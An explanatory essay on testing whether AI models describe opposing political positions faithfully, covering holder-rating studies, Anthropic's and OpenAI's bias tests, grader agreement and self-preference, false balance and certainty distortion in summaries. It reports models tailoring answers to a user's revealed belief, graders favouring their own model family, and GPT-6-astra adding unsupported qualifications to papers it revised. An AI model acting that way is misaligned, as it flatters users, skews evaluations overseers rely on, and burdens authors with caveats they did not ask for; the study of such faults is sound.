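The studies closest to an ideological Turing test for models ask people who hold a position a slightly different question. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked 1,208 Americans how well models' answers represented their perspective. Each participant wrote a short opinion on three questions, such as whether to tighten gun control, and then rated eight models' answers from 1 ("not at all represented") to 5 ("fully represented"). Participants also voted on each other's statements.

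The researchers used the votes to sort participants into opinion groups, treating people who agreed with the same statements as holding the same view. A model's answer covered a view if that group rated it at least 4 on average. The score for a question was the share of views covered. Gun control had six groups, so an answer that satisfied only the 61% who wanted stricter laws and the 5% with a mixed position would score 2/6, or 0.33. If the groups were weighted by size, it would score 0.66.

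The models averaged 0.39, so most groups did not feel well represented. Even if each group could choose its favourite of the eight answers, the score would be only 0.69. But the models were answering the question and had not been asked to describe what each group believed, so a low score can mean that an answer left out a group's view or that it misrepresented it. The models also date from early 2025 or before.

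The wording of the rating question also affects the ratings. A person whose view gets one accurate sentence in a long answer might reasonably say that the answer represents it fully or hardly at all. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) changed the instructions for a model that predicts such ratings. The model then had to judge whether any clear part of the answer matched the user's view, rather than whether the whole answer read like the user's own. To assess a paraphrase, people who hold the position should rate only the passage about it.

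Stray, Yang and colleagues come closer to that in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026). They had GPT-5.4 answer questions on 20 disputed American policies from the perspective of each side, and 7,434 Americans rated these and other answers without knowing which model had written them or how. On a scale where 0.75 means "agree", participants' approval averaged about 0.75 for answers written for their own side and just under 0.5 for answers written for the other side.

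On average, then, people accepted the model's version of their side. This wasn't a full ideological Turing test, because they had no real supporter's answer to compare it with. The model's answers also argued for a position, and people may approve of a good argument for their policy even when its reasons aren't their own.

### Do holders prefer flattery?

The same study contains the best evidence that approval from people who hold a position is an unreliable measure of accuracy. Participants rated each answer for approval, fairness and inclusion of their view. These ratings rose and fell together, so people who like an answer seem to rate it highly on everything. On average, participants rated an answer that gave only their own side at least as fair as one that gave both.

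Stray and colleagues also cite the hostile media effect, the well-replicated finding that people with strong views see even-handed coverage as biased against them. People who hold a position may therefore accept a flattering account of it and object to an accurate one.

Joan's allies might, for instance, prefer an account that adds the exemption for refugees and leaves out any worry about the character of their neighbourhoods. A model trained to get their approval would then learn to write that account.

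None of these studies gave holders a deliberately flattering account alongside an accurate one, so the size of the problem is unknown. A tester could estimate it by giving some holders an account with a flattering error and others an account with an unflattering error of about the same size. If 70% of those shown the unflattering error objected to it, and 30% of those shown the flattering one did, the estimated bias would be 40 percentage points.

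Models can add to the problem if the prompt reveals who will judge their answers. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that when the user revealed a belief, models covered fewer of the views that real people had expressed. A test that began "I want immigration held at its present level. What do people like me think?" would encourage an answer tailored to please the judge. The tester should collect the account before giving the model any information about the holders who will rate it.

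### Checking the holders

The most useful safeguard is to ask people who hold the position what they believe before showing them any paraphrase of it. For example, a survey could reveal a worry about neighbourhoods even if the same people later approved a paraphrase that left it out. People also present themselves favourably in surveys, but an anonymous survey with several reasons to choose from should be less prone to this bias than asking them to approve a finished paragraph.

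Survey data can also test whether a model can estimate how many people hold a view, which matters when it uses words like "some" and "most". *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) compares GPT-4o-mini's estimates with a large American survey on 84 policy questions. Asking the model directly for the spread of answers gave more accurate and less overconfident results than having it pose as individual voters. This fits the evidence on caricature, since a model estimating percentages isn't playing a character. Most surveys record which policies people support, but much less about why they support them.

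Testers also need to sample a camp's factions and score them separately. Suppose that 60% of Joan's allies care mainly about housing, 25% about crowded schools and 15% about neighbourhoods. They read an account that mentions only housing, and the three groups rate it 4.8, 3.2 and 1.5 out of 5. The average is

0.60 × 4.8 + 0.25 × 3.2 + 0.15 × 1.5 = 3.9

That looks respectable, but two of the three groups think the account misrepresents their position. A tester who recruited 20 allies from a housing campaign would not discover this.

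There is no established rule for how many factions to include. Stray and colleagues suggest choosing a number of positions, k, in advance and guaranteeing representation to any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/k of the population. With k = 4, the people who care about schools would just qualify and those who care about neighbourhoods would not. Groups qualify by size regardless of the quality of their arguments, which is right for a description of what a camp believes. Even members of the same faction will disagree about an account of their position, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect that this is one reason why models often failed to satisfy the largest group.

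Experts can offer some knowledge and detail that ordinary holders of a position may not. The political science students in Deas and McKeown's test marked several qualities of each summary separately, which is more informative than a single mark for approval. A historian of socialism would notice if a model confused two schools of socialism, which many socialists might miss. But an expert may expect holders to believe what the movement's theorists wrote, so expert marking is better suited to accounts of a doctrine than to accounts of what its present supporters think.

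People from the other side can help catch flattery. Martin's allies have argued with Joan's for years, so they would notice if an account of her side included an exemption for refugees that they had never heard anyone propose. Stray and colleagues expect a similar benefit from requiring approval from both sides, because people object to misleading arguments from their opponents. They leave testing this to future work.

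However, opponents' ratings of whether an account of a position is accurate should count for less than those of the people who hold it. Experimental History describes earlier research in which Republicans overestimated how many Democrats wanted open borders, and Democrats underestimated how many Republicans thought immigration could be good. Raters with such beliefs would mark down an accurate account for being too moderate. Their objections are more useful as leads to check. If Martin's allies complain that an account of Joan's position hides a worry about neighbourhoods, the survey of Joan's allies can show whether they have that worry.

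## Do models serve opposing sides equally well, and who can grade them?

A panel of Joan's allies can judge an account of their own view, but they can't tell whether the account of Martin's view is equally good. Comparing both sides on hundreds of topics would take many panels, so Anthropic and OpenAI each use a model grader, a language model that scores another model's output.

### Asking for both sides of the same case

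Anthropic published its test, Paired Prompts, in November 2025. The two prompts in a pair make the same kind of request from opposing political perspectives. One pair, for example, concerns Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. There are 1,350 pairs, enough for each of 150 topics to appear once in each of nine task types. Some tasks ask the model to argue for a position or write a persuasive essay. Others ask it to evaluate the evidence, tell a funny story or say whether it would support a policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three things:

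| Score | What the grader looks for |
|---|---|
| Even-handedness | Both requests get helpful answers of similar depth and quality |
| Opposing perspectives | An answer acknowledges the other side, through caveats or by presenting its views |
| Refusals | The model declines to help |

These were the results for six models, all of which newer ones have since replaced:

| Model | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives | Refusals |
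|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | At most 31% | Below 9% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | At most 31% | Below 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Anthropic regards the top four models as about equally even-handed. The comparison with GPT-5 is less reliable because Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives its model), while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. Anthropic found that a system prompt can noticeably change even-handedness, and Claude's system prompt includes instructions to behave in the way that scores well on this test.

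The headline percentage doesn't show which side got the worse answers. A score of 95% means that about 68 of the 1,350 pairs failed. The score would be the same whether the conservative prompt got the worse answer in all 68 or in half of them, though the first model would have a clear political bias and the second would just be erratic. The test also gives every topic the same weight, concentrates on American politics, and is limited to one answer to one short prompt.

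A high score for opposing perspectives is not obviously good in a paraphrase. If somebody asks what Joan thinks and the summariser adds Martin's reply in a sentence beginning "However", the addition takes up space and may make Joan sound less sure than she is.

None of the task types that Anthropic lists involves reporting what somebody believes. A model could write equally good essays for both parties and still misstate a candidate's position. Users do ask about such positions. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 5.75% of American conversations on the company's consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Users asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01%, and more often asked questions such as where candidates stand on an issue.

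### Scores close to the maximum

Later Claude models have scored higher on even-handedness:

| Published | Models | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 | 95% and 94% |
| April 2026 | Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 | 95% and 96% |
| September 2026 | Mythos 5.1, without a system prompt | 98.3% |
| October 2026 | Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | 99% |

The April figures come from Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), and the September figure comes from its system card for Mythos 5.1, which describes the model's pre-release tests. The previous model, Mythos 5, scored 94.9% under the same conditions, and refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1% with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic attributes the gain in even-handedness to requests for humorous stories that argue a political position and requests to convince the user of one. Both are fair to test, but neither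 has much to do with describing a view accurately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model was slightly more even-handed than Opus 5.

Newer models also mention the other side more often. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 was substantially more likely to do so than Opus 4.7. When run with its system prompt, Fable 5.1, the version of Mythos 5.1 with extra safeguards, did so more than any other recent Claude model.

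The 99% figure needs more caution. The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, reports in *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) that it could not find the number of pairs, the grader or the margin of error for that run. The site wrote 36 pairs of its own and used a judge from outside Anthropic. The judge found Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. This is consistent with 99%, but also with much lower rates. A model that passes 34 of 36 pairs could have a true rate from about 82% to 98%, and even a perfect 36 would not rule out 91%.

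When nearly every pair passes, the test can hardly distinguish one good model from another. Anthropic also published the prompts and grading instructions in 2025, so later models' training data may include them. If it does, those models' scores would still be accurate for these prompts but would be a weaker guide to how the models handle new disputes.

Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a Swedish study that tested models independently of the AI companies and outside American politics. Researchers gave six models 77 writing tasks on 107 issues from the 2026 election, which produced about 148,000 texts. They classified each text as positive, negative or neutral towards the proposal and compared the results with the parties' positions. No party clearly benefited. GPT's texts were mostly neutral, while Grok's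 differed from the other models' on migration, crime and gender. The models largely complied when the researchers told them to argue for or against a proposal.

This is good evidence of where the models' own writing leans, but a model's distance from a party doesn't measure how well it describes that party. A model in the middle of Swedish politics could still describe the parties at either end badly.

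### Five kinds of bias in one answer

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) instead grades each answer separately against a fixed standard. The test has about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the charged liberal question refers to "racist border militarization" and the charged conservative one contains the claim that the country "is being invaded". GPT-5 thinking, the version that reasons before it answers, checks each answer for five faults. The examples in the last column are invented.

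| Fault | What the grader penalises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's viewpoint on political grounds | Joan asks about the housing shortage, and the answer puts "shortage" in scare quotes |
| User escalation | Amplifying the slant of the question | Asked why there are "too many" immigrants, the answer describes a flood |
| Personal political expression | Presenting a political opinion as the model's own | "Immigration should stay at its present level" |
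| Asymmetric coverage | Favouring one legitimate view when the user hasn't asked for one side | The answer gives three reasons for Martin's policy and none for Joan's |
| Political refusals | Declining to discuss politics without a valid reason | "I can't comment on immigration" |

Two of these matter most for paraphrase. Asymmetric coverage resembles a debate summary that leaves out more of one side's arguments than the other's. Personal political expression is the reverse of over-attribution, because the model states a view as its own when it should have credited it to someone else.

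Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than earlier ones. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias, while charged ones produced a moderate amount. When bias appeared, it was usually personal opinion, asymmetric coverage or escalation. Charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones, a difference that would not be visible in a single average.

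OpenAI also applied the grader to a sample of real use and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed any sign of political bias. Most of those responses presumably had nothing to do with politics. If politics came up as often as it does with Claude, in 5.75% of cases, the rate among political answers could be as high as 0.01 / 5.75, or about 0.17%, which is still very low. But this estimate depends entirely on the grader, which was also one of the models that the test ranked best. A score of 0 is also not a natural baseline, because even the example answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity didn't score 0.

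### Do models argue better for what they already favour?

A model might give both sides the same length and the same number of reasons and still make one case more convincing. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested this on moral dilemmas and disputed questions of opinion. They asked o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 300 questions, five times each, and treated a model's most common answer as its prior belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145.

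The models debated these questions in pairs, each taking three turns of about 200 words. In the main version, both debaters wrote each turn without seeing the other's, each argued both answers, and the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, saw the arguments in both orders. All four models won more often when defending the answer they had given beforehand.

The judge, Haiku, may have favoured the same answers as the debaters, so the results may not mean that models argue better for what they favour. Haiku picked the same answer to a given question 84.5% of the time, whoever was defending it. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge's own beliefs played a substantial part. Suppose that both debaters and the judge would rather obey the law than keep a promise, a preference the models consistently showed. The debater who defends the law is then arguing for what it favours, but it wins because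 the judge already agreed.

A second comparison gave the opposite result. GPT-5-chat was given pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the answer that model favoured and one against it, without being told which was which. It tended to rate the arguments against the favoured answer as clearer, more relevant and better supported with evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest a parallel with human lying, which takes effort and often produces more elaborate stories, though they doubt how far this applies to models. The less popular answer may also need more evidence and rebuttal.

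Because the study had no human judges, it can't establish which side got the better case. It does show that the answer can depend on the grading question, since a grader who decides which argument won may prefer a different side from one who rates clarity and evidence. Neither question is quite right for a paraphrase, because a faithful account of a weak argument should lose to a stronger argument.

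Carro and colleagues also ran debates in which one model spoke first and the other could reply within the same round. The judge favoured the second speaker in all but one of the matchups. Part of that advantage comes from the debate format, because the last speaker's reply goes unanswered, but a tester who shows a grader two answers side by side should still run every pair in both orders.

### Why agreement between graders is not accuracy

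To check its grader, Anthropic had other models regrade a sample of the pairs. On even-handedness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94% of pairs and with GPT-5 on 92%. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed with each other 85% of the time. Anthropic concludes that models are substantially more consistent than people. This is probably true, but consistency doesn't show that the grades are correct.

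Some of the agreement would arise by chance. Across the six models, the grader passed about 90% of pairs. Two graders who each passed 90% at random would agree on

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

of them. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, measures how far the graders got from chance towards perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

This gives (0.92 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.56 for Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and 0.67 for the two Claude models. These figures are rough because GPT-5 graded only a sample and may have passed a different share. Agreement still looks respectable, though less impressive than 92% sounds. The correction could change the comparison with human graders in either direction, because it depends on how many pairs they passed, which Anthropic doesn't report.

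Even perfect agreement between two graders wouldn't show that they are accurate. On a pass-or-fail judgement, exactly one grader is right when they disagree, but when they agree, they could both be right or both be wrong. With 92% agreement, their average accuracy could be anywhere from 4% to 96%. An average near 4% is very unlikely, but the agreement figure doesn't rule it out. Graders are most at risk of being wrong together about faults that many models share. If both have learned to treat "inflow of foreigners" as an ordinary phrase, they will agree that a summary of Martin is neutral.

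Human graders sometimes disagree because they are careless, but a conservative and a liberal may also honestly differ over whether two essays are equally strong. A model grader that gives the same answer every time removes that disagreement from the results without resolving it.

The pairs on which the graders differed are more informative than the total. In an appendix, Anthropic reports that Claude and GPT-5 differed most when grading Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but said only that the issue was complex and that people disagree. It also passed some pairs in which one side's answer had noticeably better arguments and evidence. Claude failed both kinds. The graders applied slightly different standards of even-handedness despite having the same instructions, so a ranking of models will partly depend on which grader is used. For paraphrase,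 Claude's stricter reading is better, because an answer that says only that immigration is complicated doesn't give the reader Joan's reasons.

Anthropic also correlated the scores that different graders gave the models. The correlation between grades from Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 was 0.86 for even-handedness and 0.76 for opposing perspectives. These correlations are based on six models at most, and one outlier as far from the rest as Llama 4 can make the correlation high even if the graders rank the others differently.

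### Graders that favour their own work

Both companies chose graders from their own model families, which is a problem if models prefer their own writing. A high score alone can't prove such a preference, because the grader may really have written the better answer. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separated the two with human ratings. Nine models answered 596 prompts, and the same nine models then graded all the answers. Three trained people also rated every answer on six qualities, including faithfulness. The researchers fitted an equation that, leaving out some adjustments, reads

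grader's score = a + b × human score + c (if the grader wrote the answer) + d (if a model from the same family did)

The value of c is the bonus a grader gives itself over what the human ratings would predict. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both had a positive c, and the Claude and GPT graders also favoured other models from their own families. Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, especially for faithfulness. The bonuses were small, at around 0.02, and most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1. But the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o was about the same size, so the choice of grader could decide which came first.

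For most models the bias was weaker in summarisation than in open-ended questions, which is mildly encouraging for paraphrase. But the models are old and the researchers left out highly subjective prompts, so the results may not apply to politics. The human ratings are also an imperfect standard. All three raters agreed 81% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), averaged only 0.28. Most of the answers were good, so the raters would often have agreed without looking closely. The figures in Anthropic's check have the same weakness.

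A grader that scores its own style higher distorts a comparison of sides less than a comparison of models. If Claude adds 0.02 to the score of everything Claude writes, the accounts of Joan and Martin both gain 0.02, and the difference between them stays the same. A political bias shared by the writer and the grader does more harm, because if both lean towards Martin in the same way, the grader will report no difference between the accounts.

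Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend estimating the bias and subtracting it or, where there are no human ratings, averaging scores from graders in several model families. Averaging helps if the families make different mistakes, but models that learned from much the same public text may make the same ones.

Planted errors would test a grader more directly. A tester could write 100 faithful summaries for each side, add a matching exaggeration to each, and count how many the grader catches. Suppose it catches 90 of the exaggerations about Joan and 70 of those about Martin. A model that exaggerated both sides equally would then appear to have treated Martin better. The tester should also include the untouched summaries, because a grader that flags everything would catch every planted error.

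People can supply a check that models can't. Harrison (2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two co-authors in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in models' answers on contentious topics. The hostile media effect would lead each party to see a slant against itself, so the Democrats' perception is stronger evidence of a left-leaning slant than the Republicans'. Even so, a perceived slant doesn't show that an answer misreports anyone's position.

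### Equally good or equally bad

Reporting only the difference between the two sides' scores could be misleading even if the grader were perfect. Suppose three models each paraphrase Joan's side and Martin's side, and a reliable grader scores each paraphrase for fidelity from 0 to 1. All the numbers are invented.

| Model | Joan's side | Martin's side | Level (average) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
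| A | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

A measure of the gap alone ranks C level with B and puts both above A, even though C misrepresents everybody. Joan's allies and Martin's would both be better off with A than with C, including the side that A treats worse. Paired Prompts partly protects against this, since its criteria include helpfulness as well as equal treatment. But two fluent, detailed caricatures could still pass, because an answer can be helpful without being faithful.

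The average alone has the opposite fault. It puts A first, although A serves Martin's side worse than B does. Choosing between A and B requires a decision about how much inequality matters, and a single score has to build that decision in:

score = level − w × gap

A and B tie at w = 0.25, where 0.80 − 0.20w = 0.75. A wins below that weight and B wins above it. Setting w at 0.5 is the same as judging each model by the side it serves worse, which gives A 0.70 and B 0.75. That is an attractive rule for a public service, where neither side should get a poor account so that the other can get an excellent one. C never beats B, and it beats A only if w is above 2.

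Reasonable people will choose different weights, so a test should publish each side's score. Anyone can then calculate the level, the gap and its direction.

When a test covers many topics, the gap between the two sides should be averaged both with and without its sign. Suppose a model favours the left by 0.20 on half the topics and the right by 0.20 on the other half. The signed average is zero because the model has no overall party bias, while the unsigned average is 0.20 because it treated one side worse on every topic. Chance errors inflate the unsigned average. If each side's score has a standard error of 0.05, a perfectly fair model would have an average unsigned gap of about 0.06, so a tester should compare the result with 0.06 rather than zero.

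### A perfect score for copying

A fourth model, D, could outscore all three by repeating its source. Given "I would hold immigration at its present level until more homes are built," it writes "Joan would hold immigration at its present level until more homes are built," and it does the same for Martin. Its fidelity is 1.00 for each side and its gap is zero, but it hasn't paraphrased anything. Its output wouldn't help a reader who couldn't follow the original or wanted to know what Joan meant by "level".

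A simple guard is to measure the longest run of words that the paraphrase shares with the source, outside quotation marks. D's sentence shares twelve words in a row, while the faithful version, "Joan would keep immigration where it is now until there is more housing," shares no two in a row. A tester could fail any paraphrase whose longest shared run exceeds some limit, not counting names and technical terms that have no good substitute.

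The guard should work only as a limit, because a model that earned extra marks for every word it changed would start to replace words that mattered, and might turn "present level" into "present barrier". Perplexity's rewording of the union leader's "savage pay cuts" shows how easily a substitution can go wrong when the exact words matter.

For longer sources, the paraphrase also needs a length limit. A model can copy three sentences from Martin's speech accurately and still present a weak man if all three are about canteen food. In the open task, a model has no source to copy, but it can recite a movement's slogans. People who hold the position may well approve of the slogans, but an outsider learns little from them about the reasons behind it.

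The tester should measure copying separately for each side. A model might quote Martin at length but paraphrase Joan, perhaps because it saw his phrases more often in training. Martin's score would then be higher because copying leaves less room for error, and the gap between the scores would be little evidence of how well the model understood either of them.

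## When does fair treatment become false balance?

A summary that treats two sides equally well can still mislead if the evidence strongly favours one of them. Suppose nineteen in twenty engineers think a dam is safe, and a report quotes one who does and one who doesn't. Readers will probably think engineers are divided. Most of the research on this kind of false balance comes from studies of newspapers.

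### Balance in the news

*Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) sampled 636 news stories on global warming published between 1988 and 2002 in four leading American newspapers. Of these, 340 covered whether humans were contributing to the warming. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, had said with growing confidence that they were. Yet 53% of the 340 stories gave roughly equal attention to that view and to the view that natural fluctuations could explain all the warming. Another 35% mentioned both views but stressed the human contribution, which came closest to the science. About 6% stressed doubts about the human contribution, and 6% didn't mention those doubts.

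The 53% figure pools all fifteen years, although the evidence grew stronger over that period. The IPCC first reported a "discernible" human influence in its second assessment, published in 1996, so a reporter who called the question open in 1991 was less wrong than one who did so in 2002. But newspaper coverage moved away from the scientific view as the evidence grew. Most stories stressed the human contribution in 1988 and 1989, and balanced stories became the norm from 1990.

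Boykoff and Boykoff also found that 78% of the stories on what to do about warming gave balanced accounts, and counted this as bias because scientists had called for immediate and mandatory action. Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008) accepts that coverage of the science had a false-balance problem, but objects that Boykoff and Boykoff conflate scientific findings with judgments about what people ought to do. The objection is a good one, because physics can be used to estimate how much warming a tonne of carbon dioxide causes, but not to decide how much people today should give up to prevent it.

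Coverage of climate science has since improved. In *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?*, McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021) examined 4,856 articles published in five countries from 2005 to 2019. CIRES, an environmental research institute at the University of Colorado, reports that most of the coverage was accurate.

### Can readers correct for it?

In *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) tested whether telling readers how many experts were on each side would keep false balance from misleading them.

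In three experiments, Americans estimated a review website's scores for ten unnamed films, from 0 to 100. Everyone saw how many critics had given each film a positive, mixed or negative review. One group also read an excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative, labelled as such. In the third experiment, where participants had to rate each excerpt to ensure that they read it, the excerpts lowered the average estimate for the five acclaimed films from 88.9 to 84.0. The average for the five mediocre films stayed at about 54. Participants who had read the excerpts also thought that the critics agreed less in general. The effect on the scores was smaller in the other two experiments.

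Koehler then showed 393 people one of four statements, along with the percentages of a panel of leading economists who agreed and disagreed with it:

| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason why American wages have stagnated | 40% | 35% | 24% |
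| A higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

Some participants also read a comment from one economist on each side. For the first two statements, reading the comments made participants think the economists agreed less, and made them less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. For the last two, the comments made little difference. One of the few economists who disagreed about taxis had written that higher fares were "probably a good policy, but some people will lose." The label "disagree" suggested stronger opposition than this comment did.

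The effects were modest. When participants predicted how many of 20 further economists would agree with the statement, the comments had no statistically significant effect of this kind. Some participants may have understood the numbers and still seen disagreement among experts as a reason for caution. Koehler also chose topics that few people have strong opinions about, so the effect could be larger or smaller for vaccines or climate change. Still, these participants saw exact figures, which readers of a summary seldom do.

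The usual remedy for false balance is weight-of-evidence reporting, in which a journalist presents both views and says where most experts stand. Northwestern University's *The Dangers of Balanced Climate Change Reporting* describes experiments in which a statement of the expert consensus reduced the weight readers gave to people who deny climate change. Such a statement is worth including, but Koehler's result suggests it may not cancel the effect of quoting one person from each side.

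### Due weight instead of equal space

Wikipedia's editors use a principle called due weight instead of giving every view equal space. An article should cover each significant view in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources on the subject, regardless of how many editors or members of the public hold it. A minority view gets a shorter description, and the view of a tiny minority may get none. The article on the Earth can therefore omit the belief that the planet is flat, while an article about that belief can explain it at length and still make clear that it is false.

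How much space a view gets depends on the question the article answers, and the same principle applies to a model's answers. A model doesn't need to mention the flat-Earth view when someone asks what shape the Earth is, but it should explain the reasons people hold that view when someone asks why they do.

When a summary of a debate must stick to its source, due weight applies only to what the summariser adds about the evidence, not to how much of the debate each side takes up.

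Deciding which sources are reliable is difficult because the two sides often disagree about that too. Counting documents avoids the decision but can itself create false balance. For example, one prompt in *ConflictScore* (2026), a measure of how models handle conflicting evidence, tells a model to avoid definitive claims unless multiple documents "clearly and consistently" support them, and to use phrases like "some sources suggest" when the evidence varies. A model that followed this exactly might hedge a well-established finding because one bad document out of ten denied it.

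### Do models treat settled science as open?

*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) is the most direct recent test of whether models please sceptical users by presenting the scientific consensus as one opinion among several. Cheon collected 135,000 answers from three small open models about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution, while varying whether the user sounded neutral, concerned or sceptical. On climate change, the main test, a model grader found little false balance, giving the answers close to the lowest possible score however sceptical the user was. Llama 3.1 8B even used phrases that assert the consensus about three times as often with strongly sceptical users as with neutral ones.

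A model may use such phrases more often just because a sceptic has raised the subject. But an independent judge also found Llama's answer to the sceptic more assertive in 64% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Llama was less dependable in other cases. It asserted the consensus slightly less often when rebutting vaccine myths for sceptical users. Over five increasingly sceptical messages about climate change, its corrections of myths became firmer, but its statements of established facts became less firm. The three models are small and old, and their training data probably contained many rebuttals of these famous myths, so the results are weak evidence about how current assistants handle less familiar questions.

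The wording of a request can also produce false certainty. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) asked models for a yes or no and a brief explanation. The share of answers with balanced reasoning was usually zero and never above 11%, although the models often avoided a direct answer on abortion and LGBT rights. The models were mostly following instructions, but a user who demands a yes or no on an open question will probably get an answer that sounds more certain than the evidence warrants.

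### Findings without their qualifications

Models also create false certainty when they summarise research. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the originals, which were 200 abstracts from leading scientific and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. They looked for three changes that make a conclusion broader:

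- A claim about particular or quantified people becomes a claim about a whole category.
- A result in the past tense, about the people in the study, moves into the present tense.
- A description becomes a recommendation.

One study found that two specific weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's output described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, but omitted the doses, the comparison with a placebo and the 26-week period.

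The next table gives the share of texts with at least one broad conclusion, for the 100 medical abstracts and some of the newer models' summaries of them.

| Text | Plain request for a summary | Request that also warned against inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | Not applicable |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

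Across the models, the warning against inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, though Claude was an exception. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared three of the models with experts who had summarised the same 100 full articles for other doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high for the models' summaries as for the experts'.

These rates don't measure how often the summaries would mislead a patient. Changing "coffee did not increase" to "coffee does not increase", which many readers would barely notice, counts as much as dropping a drug's dose. Peters and Chin-Yee also didn't assess whether the broader conclusions were true, which is the right choice when the task is to be faithful to the source.

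Newer models have the same problem, but they don't all err in the same direction. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had models rewrite 397 one-sentence scientific findings in the style of the New York Times. GPT-5.4-mini then judged whether the original or the rewrite sounded more certain.

| Model | Rewrite more certain | Rewrite less certain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 25% |
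| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% |

Newspaper style encourages confident wording, but it can't fully explain the changes in certainty. Five smaller models still changed the certainty of 38% to 64% of the findings when they only had to paraphrase them. The same grader judged that real news reports of these findings had changed it in 24% of cases, although their writers had different material and aims.

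Many of the changes may be slight, because the grader counted any difference it detected, and people often disagree about such differences. GPT-5.4-mini matched the average human judgement somewhat better than a typical person did. Belem and colleagues also checked whether models inflate the claims they believe, and found no meaningful connection between belief and inflation. This is mildly reassuring for contested positions, because it suggests the models weren't simply strengthening the side they favoured.

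Neither study offers a dependable fix. Peters and Chin-Yee found fewer broad conclusions when they set a model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to zero. Belem and colleagues found that models distorted certainty more often at that setting. They also added three instructions to the prompt, including one to preserve the original's certainty. Together, these instructions reduced the share of distorted news rewrites from 64% to 42%, and the models then raised and lowered certainty about equally often.

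Some models now add too many qualifications. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, asked twelve models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers so that they would hold up under peer review. GPT-6-astra softened 38% of the claims and explicitly rejected another 8%, while Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12% and rejected 0.4%. GPT-6-astra also added doubts and limits that the paragraphs didn't support. None of the models did this when asked only to polish the text, so a model told to check claims as it summarises may be more likely to add unsupported qualifications than one told only to summarise.

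Two doctoral students compared GPT-6-astra's rewrites with the full papers and found that most of its rejections corrected real overstatements, while most of the added qualifications were redundant. An author may be grateful to have an overstatement corrected, but a paraphrase that corrects it would credit the author with caution they didn't show.
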